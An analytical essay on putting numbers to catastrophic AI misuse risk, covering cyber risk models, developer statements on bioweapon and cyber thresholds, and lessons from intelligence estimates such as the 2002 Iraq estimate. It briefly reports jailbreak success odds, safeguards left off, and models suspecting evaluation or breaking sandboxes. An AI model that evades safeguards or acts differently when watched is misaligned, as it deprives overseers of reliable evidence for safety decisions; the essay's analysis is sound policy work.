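Cybercrime is a more promising subject for this method than biological attacks by lone wolves, because it happens every day, while those attacks are so rare that modellers have almost no cases to learn from. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a general procedure on behalf of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They want it to support statements such as "if a model scores above a certain level on this test, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

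In December 2025, much the same team applied the procedure in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state agencies that steal secrets. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

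Murray and colleagues calculate a cyberattack's chance of success by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing data from it. Estimators judged the chance of each step given success at the one before, so the method accounts for dependence between steps. Small improvements compound, so if AI raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 60% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from 8% to 17%.

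The estimates are conditional on AI systems' scores on two tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each input, the estimators considered an AI system able to solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. For example, they might be asked how many criminals would attempt ransomware attacks (locking or stealing data and demanding payment) if they had access to such a system.

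This design lets an analyst enter a new test score and read off the estimated risk without convening a new panel. The results that Murray and colleagues label "state of the art" are for October 2025 and use scores of 55% on Cybench for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for OpenAI's o3. By October 2026 both systems were at least a year old, so those results no longer describe the best AI available.

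### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part in a Delphi study. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They answered again after an online discussion led by superforecasters. A single model with ten inputs and five levels of difficulty required 50 estimates per round, which made the work slow, so the human panel covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

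For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates came within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if simulated experts gave half the human figure for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage, their total would be an eighth of the human one. In the actual comparison, the human estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

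Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts made a clear logical error by sometimes giving a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. One of the humans also made a mistake, giving an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline value, apparently because he or she had overlooked the baseline.

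Murray and colleagues combined the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing all the inputs for each run from a single expert. This preserves differences between the experts' outlooks that averaging each input would lose. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% success rate and another expects 1,000 with a 50% success rate. Their totals are 1 and 500 successful attacks, which average about 250. Averaging the inputs first would give 505 attacks with a 30% success rate, or about 150 successful attacks.

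### Seven models out of nine

In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The largest proportional increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. A system able to solve every task in both tests would raise the losses further. No single factor explained the increases across all the models.

Estimated losses fell in the other two models, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found a flaw in the simulated experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. This difference alone can lower an average.

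For quantities, the models calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $5 million but could be anything from zero to $100 million, the average is $20 million. If a simulated expert then narrows the range to between $2 million and $8 million, the average falls by three-quarters to $5 million, even though the most likely damage is still $5 million.

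This flaw lowers the estimates with AI, so it cannot explain the seven increases. But it makes comparisons between models less reliable, because the effect is strongest where the baseline range was most lopsided.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can still help set priorities. That seems reasonable for the ransomware model with human estimates, but ranking all nine scenarios would mean relying on simulated experts whose errors vary between scenarios.

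The models are also less informative about catastrophes than about ordinary crime. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean $1 billion every year or a $100 billion disaster once a century. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find rare extremes hard to estimate and that modeling them separately would probably be more accurate. They also acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of a loss above a given size.

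### From a test score to real harm

All these models rely on inferring what people would do with an AI system from what it does in a test. According to Murray and colleagues, no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score with any of the inputs to their models. Experts estimate the connection instead, so the result is no more precise than their judgement, even if the score is precise.

The result for fraudulent emails illustrates the problem. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether an AI system can deceive people, as such an email must. Murray and colleagues list this gap as a limitation, yet their largest estimated increase at the 2025 level is for this kind of attack. The simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised messages and gather information about targets. They may well have been right, but they based their estimates mostly on general knowledge about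 AI rather than on the two scores.

Righetti starts from a trial, which is closer to the harm because it measures what people can do with AI rather than what AI can do alone. The two can differ, as the written virology test and the laboratory trial with novices suggested. But the volunteers in a trial are not attackers. They have a working laboratory and no reason to hide, and researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of people who want to commit mass murder.

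No test of an AI system measures attackers' intent either. Righetti's model gives intent an explicit number, which readers can at least challenge. The cyber models include it in their estimates of how many attackers there are and how often they attack, which are among the quantities on which human and simulated experts differed most.

Neither set of estimates allows for new defences. Righetti counts existing ones, including DNA order screening, law enforcement and quarantines, but assumes that nobody adds more. Murray and colleagues describe attackers' use of AI in detail but hold defences fixed because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, because determined people can still get around most safeguards. Their estimates are therefore conditional on a high score, unchanged defences and ineffective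 safeguards, but a reader could easily remember only the score.

Including safeguards can change the risk estimate considerably. If only 30% of would-be attackers could get past an AI system's restrictions, for example, Righetti's probability would rise from 0.15% to about 0.4% instead of 1.0%. But attackers adapt, as in the earlier models of terrorism, and might switch to a system with weaker restrictions, which would make the 30% too low.

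Tests also become less useful as AI systems approach a perfect score. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in October 2025. Once a system solves every task, the risk model gives its highest estimate, which cannot rise further for more capable systems. Analysts would then need a harder test and new expert judgements about how its scores relate to harm.

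### The case for explicit numbers

The modellers accept much of this criticism. They reply, as defenders of nuclear war estimates do, that explicit numbers are easier to challenge. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong. But if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay level, its makers can look for the mistake.

This is a fair argument for cybercrime, although the check would be rough. Victims often conceal attacks, losses vary from year to year for other reasons, and better defences could hide a real increase in attackers' abilities. There would be almost nothing to check for epidemics, because even if the annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, there would still be a 90% chance of none in the following decade.

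Murray and colleagues also hope regulators could set limits on AI risk like those in aviation, where American rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can test components thousands of times and learn from millions of flights. A limit on the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic would have to rely on estimates that differ between reviewers by a factor of ten or more.

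The reply is most convincing about disagreement, because anyone who uses Righetti's model must enter specific assumptions. An adviser who thinks AI would make people more capable but no more willing to attack would get 0.69% from the rounded inputs instead of 1.14%. One who thinks only science and engineering graduates would benefit, and would be no more willing to attack, would get 0.47%. Each could then say what evidence would change the estimate. The review did locate disagreement this way, tracing much of the gap between Righetti and the experts to the number of people AI would enable.

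Advisers can use a model to find disagreements only about the inputs it contains. Two advisers using the cyber models might agree on every number and never discuss how defenders would respond to AI, because the models have no input for it. Some disagreements will also persist after advisers have identified them. Larger trials could narrow the estimates of laboratory success, but Righetti expects the share of people who would attempt an attack to remain much harder to estimate. Government agencies with private information may be able to improve that estimate if they can share enough of it with the people building the models.

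## What AI developers report, and whether intelligence practice can serve as a template

Officials rely heavily on the developer of a new AI system to learn how dangerous it is, because the developer tests it first and can see how people use it. The leading developers publish detailed test results, but they usually describe the remaining risk with a word such as "low" rather than a probability.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

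With each new model, Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a document on the model's tests and safeguards. It also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
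- CB-2: the model can replace the rare, world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, shows how much judgement these categories require. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.221, and narrowly passed Anthropic's benchmark on two long virology tasks. But in a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero.

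Anthropic summarizes this evidence as showing that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later in the same card, the company writes that the model "may cross" the threshold and that it treats such models "conservatively" as having crossed it. These claims differ because someone who sees a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability may sensibly treat it as having that capability without concluding that it does.

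Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from known weapons, with its safeguards in place, as "low, but still not negligible". One reader could take this to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, and another a 2% chance. For an event that kills 100,000 people, expected deaths would be 10 a year under the first reading and 2,000 under the second.

The rating is also conditional, because it assumes that the safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that these safeguards had not always been running. The gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is commentary on the disclosure, notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons, though not above "low".

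Suppose the annual risk is 0.1% if the filters work and 1% if they fail. A 10% chance of failure brings the overall risk to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%, almost double the figure for working filters. A reader who is told only that the risk is "low" cannot adjust it for the chance that the filters fail.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without detailed human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

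On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model "meets" it. The final wording is clear about capability, but the first two are compatible with almost any probability, so readers in August could not tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 10% or 80%.

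*Path to Astra* contains several percentages, but none is a probability of harm. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. This is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other layers of protection, but it shows why officials should not read a 91.5% refusal rate as a 91.5% chance of safety.

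OpenAI judges that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm for release. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release publicly. The two statements are compatible if the Axios description refers to a model without adequate safeguards, but it omits that condition.

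Some news coverage also described the capability as a risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra represents a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Readers could take that to mean a disastrous attack is likely, but OpenAI had concluded that Astra was capable of one and that its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes misuse mainly through evidence and gaps in evidence. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Governments commissioned the review for policymakers, who therefore also learn mostly what developers could not rule out, rather than how likely it was.

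### Rules that need no stated risk

Developers can use such vague statements because their policies require only a decision about safeguards. In an *if-then* policy, a company commits in advance to particular measures if a model reaches a particular capability. OpenAI therefore did not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack before restricting work on Astra. When it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

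Anthropic acted on similar grounds in 2025. According to its *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons.

An if-then rule such as "If the model passes this test, we will restrict access" is a commitment, whereas a conditional estimate such as "If the model passes this test, the annual risk of an epidemic is 1.5%" is a belief about the world. A company can fully keep its commitment even when the belief behind it is wrong, for instance because the restrictions don't stop attackers.

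The company still has to judge the risk when it chooses the rule's threshold and safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an average of $5 billion in harm if a model has a certain capability. They are worth having if the chance that the model has the capability is above 1%. "Cannot rule out" is then a reasonable trigger, because tests can rarely show that the chance is below 1%. If the safeguards cost $2.5 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%, and the same trigger would be far too cautious. An outsider who sees only the rule cannot check this reasoning.

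Developers take some precautions that are not tied to any threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

### What the European code asks for

The European Commission asks developers for more in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks.

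Developers who sign the chapter agree to write scenarios for each major risk, model how those scenarios could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They also define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when they will pass the highest level they have already reached.

This is closer to an intelligence estimate than an if-then rule is, because it addresses how likely the harm is. But the Code allows a developer to give numerical ranges, a table that combines words for probability and severity, or a single score such as "moderate". Anthropic says it complies with the Code through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and "low, but still not negligible" appears to be an answer the Code allows. The Code has no common scale for these words, so officials cannot assume that one company's "moderate" risk is greater than another's "low" one.

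### Conditions that testers can check

Intelligence practice could help make these statements more precise. Naming a condition works better in forecasts about AI than in forecasts about many wars, because testers can often find out within weeks whether a model meets it. For example, the survey condition about matching top virologists was met, and other evaluators could confirm it.

But a developer can report test scores without saying what score would cross a threshold. In an exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No plan from the exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with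 that judgement but asked what result would have changed it. The same objection would apply to an intelligence analyst who wrote "if the front collapses" without saying how far the front had to move.

The definition of a threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of CB-2 described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a specialist sounds harder than assisting a team. "CB-2 not reached" may therefore mean something different before and after the change.

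Models may also behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic acknowledges this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A well-written condition would therefore specify the test, the score, the tester and whether the safeguards were on.

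### Confidence ratings and dissent

The intelligence agencies' practice of rating confidence separately from likelihood also transfers well to AI developers. Anthropic already describes its uncertainty, but it sometimes combines confidence and likelihood in a single rating. In August 2026 it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, an investment site, the company said its arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose "low" because it was less certain.

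Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%, the overall risk is about 0.11%, eleven times the more likely value. But an official needs to know why the rating rose, because better safeguards may be the priority if the danger has grown, and more testing may be if the evidence has weakened. A separate confidence rating would distinguish the two cases.

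American National Intelligence Estimates can also record disagreement. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the majority view that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Outside reviewers can record disagreement about AI risk. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. After seeing some non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating.

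Not every outside test assesses the developer's conclusion about risk. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it looked for evidence on whether the model would speed up AI research. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. An official who reads that outsiders tested a model should ask whether they also assessed the developer's conclusion about risk. Both METR reviews concern automated research, but outsiders could review ratings of misuse in the same way.

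### Many attackers and no single leader

The 2022 estimate about Russia concerned one leader and the small group around him. American agencies could intercept conversations, watch weapons depots and send the CIA director to meet a Russian counterpart. Developers who worry about an AI-assisted epidemic don't know who the attackers would be, and many of them may not yet have decided to attack.

The nearest equivalent to intelligence on attackers is what developers learn from monitoring their own systems. Anthropic (2026) described misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that five of Anthropic's case studies involved work that could support biological weapons. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said that people do not openly announce a plan to kill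 everybody. The company added that the same information can help make a biological weapon or a vaccine.

In a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, according to The Western Journal's *Anthropic* (2026). These records can show how some state laboratories use AI, but they are much less informative about lone attackers because a developer sees only its own customers and cannot count the plotters it fails to notice.

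A single intelligence report can also change an estimate about a leader far more than an estimate about a population. A reliable source who heard Putin reject nuclear use could have lowered an estimate of 50% to 10%. Catching one person who wanted to start an epidemic would show that such people exist, which risk modellers already assume, but not whether there are ten others or a thousand. Intelligence methods would be more useful for a known terrorist group or a state weapons programme, where agencies can follow particular people and purchases.

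### Estimates that go out of date

The condition in the Kherson estimate could be met only until the Russian troops crossed the river. Conditions about AI can also become obsolete quickly, but because models meet them. In December 2025 OpenAI was preparing for the possibility that each new model might reach High in cybersecurity. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and in September it declared that Astra had reached Critical. An expert panel that took three months to produce an estimate for High would have had about four months left before an estimate was needed for Critical.

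Agencies could prepare by asking experts for estimates at several levels at once, like those in the cyber risk models. Each estimate would also need a review date. But estimates for distant levels will probably be worse, because experts must imagine a model that no one has used and guess what defences will exist by then.

### Small risks on a scale made for larger ones

The official likelihood scales used in intelligence are poorly suited to estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's first panel put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI system matched top virologists. The lowest band on the American scale runs from 1% to 5%, so 1.5% is "almost no chance" and 0.3% has no term. On the British scale, both are a "remote chance".

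A fivefold increase would therefore barely change the verbal description. Yet for an event that kills at least 100,000 people, it would raise the expected toll from at least 300 deaths a year to at least 1,500. By contrast, an increase from 50% to 56%, in the middle of the American scale, changes the wording from "roughly even chance" to "likely".

The British risk register's finer bands would separate 0.3% from 1.5%. Frequencies would also work, since 3 in 1,000 and 15 in 1,000 are easy to compare. Neither solution removes the disagreement among experts. The second panel's answers varied so widely that placing its median in a narrow band would falsely imply agreement.

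Developers can cause larger misunderstandings when they use probability words without a scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls one severe form of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who applied the American scale would take the first phrase to mean 5–20%. If "somewhat likely" means "likely", or 55–80%, the chance that the problem exists and its harm is not mitigated would be between 1% and 9%. Anthropic calls the overall risk low, so it presumably has a much smaller number in mind, but readers cannot tell this from the words alone.

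### A model statement on misuse

The second panel's published figures are enough to draft a conditional estimate modeled on the earlier warning about Sylvania. The confidence rating and review date are illustrative additions.

> If researchers repeat the 2025 laboratory trial in 2026 with newer AI models, and about 25% of novices with AI complete all three core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, there is about a 0.7% chance (7 in 1,000) that people will cause an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage. If only about 5% of the AI group succeed, the chance is about 0.3% (3 in 1,000). Both figures are medians from a panel of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and both include accidents. Confidence in them is low, because the panel's answers about the overall risk in 2028 varied enormously and nobody has a proven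 record of forecasting such outbreaks. The panel's median forecast for the AI group in such a trial was 7%, so 25% would be a surprise. Analysts should review these estimates when results from a new trial come out, or by June 2027 if none have.

This is more useful than "low", because it specifies an event, a year and a result that would change the estimate. But it has serious faults. The 7% is a forecast of how many novices would succeed. The statement omits the probability of a result as high as 25%, which a reader needs to calculate the overall risk. If that probability were 10%, and every other result implied a risk of 0.3%, the overall estimate would be 0.34%, so the alarming scenario would hardly affect it.

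The condition is also less precise than it looks. If 19 of 77 participants succeeded, the measured rate would be about 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 35%. The statement includes no estimate for a result of 15%, and officials might treat a chance difference of a few participants as a change in the danger.

The statement also doesn't isolate misuse of AI, because it counts laboratory accidents and attacks by people who need no AI. Subtracting 0.3% from 0.7% wouldn't isolate it either, because a trial result of 25% would also be a sign of faster AI progress in general, as o3's early success on the virology test was. An official deciding whether to require DNA screening would need to know how much screening would reduce the 0.7%. The first panel estimated the combined effect of screening and jailbreak protection, but under a different condition.

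### The case against a numerical template

Critics could conclude from these faults that developers should not publish probabilities of catastrophe. One reason is that a company with a product to sell would have too much freedom in choosing the number. It could consult superforecasters instead of specialists in AI risk, or report a median instead of a mean, and these choices can make the result several times higher or lower without anyone lying.

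Probability estimates could also weaken the if-then rules. If a test result automatically triggers safeguards, a company under commercial pressure has little room to argue. If the rule instead allowed release whenever the estimated annual risk was below 0.5%, the company could argue that the risk was 0.4% rather than 0.6%, and no evidence could settle the dispute. Critics can also object that consulting a panel takes months, while a developer may have to act overnight, as OpenAI did in August.

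These are good reasons to keep the automatic rules, but not to prefer the word "low" to a number. "Low" is already a judgement of probability, and a company has even more freedom in choosing a word than a number. Someone who publishes 0.3% must at least say which event and year it covers, and others can then ask a different panel the same question.

Developers could therefore keep test results as the trigger and publish probabilities as background. An outside body could select the experts and report the full range of their answers, which would make it harder for the company to choose a convenient figure. For the second panel, it would report that a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. An official could then see that "low" covered both views and ask whether the safeguards would still be strong enough if the more worried forecasters were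 right.

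## How classification and secrecy distort the estimates

To judge whether a rating such as "low" is justified, an official needs to see the evidence behind it, but governments and companies keep much of that evidence secret. Governments mainly use *classification*, which limits a document to people with a security clearance and a reason to read it. Secrecy can protect an informant's life, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Someone also has to rewrite a classified estimate before the public can read it.

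The October 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons is an unusually well-documented example. A Senate committee later compared the secret and public versions and asked the officials responsible why they differed.

### Iraq, October 2002

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies had never written one specifically on that subject. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), they finished it in three weeks, although such work normally takes months. They issued the classified estimate on 1 October, and Tenet published an unclassified white paper three days later. Congress authorised the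 use of force the following week.

In the classified version, the agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them believed it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They also gave a conditional estimate that Iraq, "if left unchecked", would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. A reader weighing an invasion would want to know whether inspections and sanctions counted as checks.

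Some caveats disappeared before anyone wrote for the public. Two CIA analysts told Senate staff that the opening summary, the "key judgments", should have read "we judge" or "we assess" that Iraq had these weapons, as the more carefully worded main text did. An analyst from the State Department's intelligence bureau pointed out that many readers never read past the key judgments.

The hurry also hid some disagreement. Another analyst from the same bureau doubted that Iraq was developing a drone to deliver biological agents but did not join the Air Force's written dissent, and blamed the speed of the process. Most analysts, however, thought more time would not have changed their basic conclusions, and the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed that haste did not cause the fundamental flaws.

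### What the public version left out

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge" that all its key aspects are active | All its key aspects are active |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes Iraq tried to buy | Most agencies see compelling evidence of a uranium enrichment effort; the Department of Energy thinks the tubes are probably not part of it | Most specialists think the tubes are for enrichment; "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
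| New drone | Probably for delivering biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think it is probably for delivering biological agents |
| Biological attack on US territory | If the regime feared an attack that threatened its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The official who supervised the white paper said he had told the drafters to avoid "we" purely for style, because he did not know whether the paper would name an author. But a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still included phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests", so the drafters could have expressed uncertainty in 2002 without relying on "we".

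"We judge" is a weak caveat because it fits a 60% likelihood as well as a 95% one. Losing the words "little specific information" mattered more, because those words showed how weak the basis for the stockpile figures was. Analysts would now express that weakness as low confidence.

Officials said they did not name the dissenting agencies because Iraq could use the rocket explanation as a cover story if it learned that an American agency believed it. But the drafters disclosed that explanation by writing that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. They concealed only that the sceptics included the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts.

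Even in the classified version, the phrase "most agencies" exaggerated the agreement about the tubes. Four agencies thought the tubes were for the nuclear programme and two did not. But two of the four, the National Security Agency and the imagery agency, collect intelligence and do not produce analysis from all sources. The agencies that produce such analysis were split two to two.

### A condition that reversed the advice

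The most serious omission was the condition attached to an attack on the United States. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of such an attack was 1% if Saddam Hussein felt secure and 20% if he expected an invasion to overthrow him. A reader who saw the condition would count the extra 19 percentage points against invading, but one who saw only that Iraq could attack the American homeland might count the same danger as a reason to invade.

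Another official considered including the judgements about when Iraq would use its weapons. He left them out partly because the agencies had low confidence in them, and partly because publishing them would be "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". That is a reasonable argument for omitting the subject, but it doesn't justify mentioning an attack without stating the conditions under which Iraq might launch one.

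Days later, Tenet released a similar condition in a letter to the Senate committee's chairman dated 7 October. He wrote that Iraq appeared for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but that Saddam would probably become much less constrained if he concluded that an American-led attack could no longer be deterred. Since the letter disclosed what the white paper had left out, protecting secrets evidently did not require the omission.

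Public speeches left out still more of the uncertainty. On the same day as Tenet's letter, President George W. Bush warned that final proof could come as "a mushroom cloud". Senator Wyden's office (2004) later noted that the agencies had written with much less urgency in the white paper.

### What the Senate committee found

The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public". It also found that leaving out the names of dissenting agencies gave an incomplete picture of the debate, and that the white paper's account of the threat to American territory was inconsistent with the classified estimate. The committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the committee's Democratic members strongly disagreed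 with that finding.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee found that the main classified judgements were also overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. The agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainty even to policymakers, who could read the secret version. Keeping every caveat in the white paper would have given the public a more honest account of the estimate, but the estimate would still have been wrong.

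The classified estimate also contained confidence ratings that nobody had defined, according to the 2019 paper on confidence levels that ODNI (2024) released. In response to the failures over Iraq and the September 11 attacks, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviewers to check whether analysts "properly caveat" their judgements. That law led to the first version of ICD 203. The 2019 paper was unclassified but marked for official use only, so most readers could not see its discussion of how to explain uncertainty to them until 2024.

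### Checking the estimate afterwards

Few secret estimates receive as thorough a public check as this one. The United States occupied Iraq and searched it for weapons without success, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) compared the prewar judgements with what investigators found.

Neither conditional judgement was properly tested. The invasion of March 2003 ended the possibility of leaving Iraq "unchecked", so nobody can know whether it would then have built a nuclear weapon. The invasion met the other condition, because it threatened the regime's survival, but Iraq had no biological weapons to use. The judgement about Saddam's intentions depended on the assumption that he had them, so the outcome is weak evidence of what he would have done if he had.

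According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), the White House approved the release of the estimate's key judgments in July 2003, during a controversy over one of its claims. When the archive, a nongovernmental research group, asked for the full estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages in June 2004. Only 14 of them contained text, almost all of which was already public.

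The agency also initially cut a reported 50% of the Senate committee's own report, but after a month of argument it agreed to cut only 16%. It therefore could not justify keeping much of the other text secret. The Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) argues that the intelligence failure had by then been evident from open sources for many months.

The White House refused even senators with clearances the relevant President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence reports prepared for the president, so the committee could not fully establish whether intelligence judgements had reached policymakers properly. The committee also could not obtain an October 2001 CIA paper on Iraq's ties to terrorism, because only recipients of the Daily Brief had received it.

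A later CIA paper, from June 2002, examined links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The agency's deputy director for intelligence had asked the writers to "lean far forward" and stretch the evidence as far as it would go, an approach the introductory note described as "purposefully aggressive". The paper's conclusions were therefore conditional on an instruction to look for connections, and anyone who quoted them without the note would present a speculative exercise as the CIA's best judgement.

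### Whether people trust a secret more

A reader who cannot examine the evidence may rely on its classification label instead. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) argue that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality, a claim they tested in three experiments on American foreign policy.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* describes three experiments. In the first, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In the second, participants read documents presented as coming from the State Department and the National Security Council, and judged them to be of higher quality when they were labelled secret. The third tested the same idea with only a National Security Council document. In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers add that people also thought decisions were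 wiser when the same information behind them was labelled secret.

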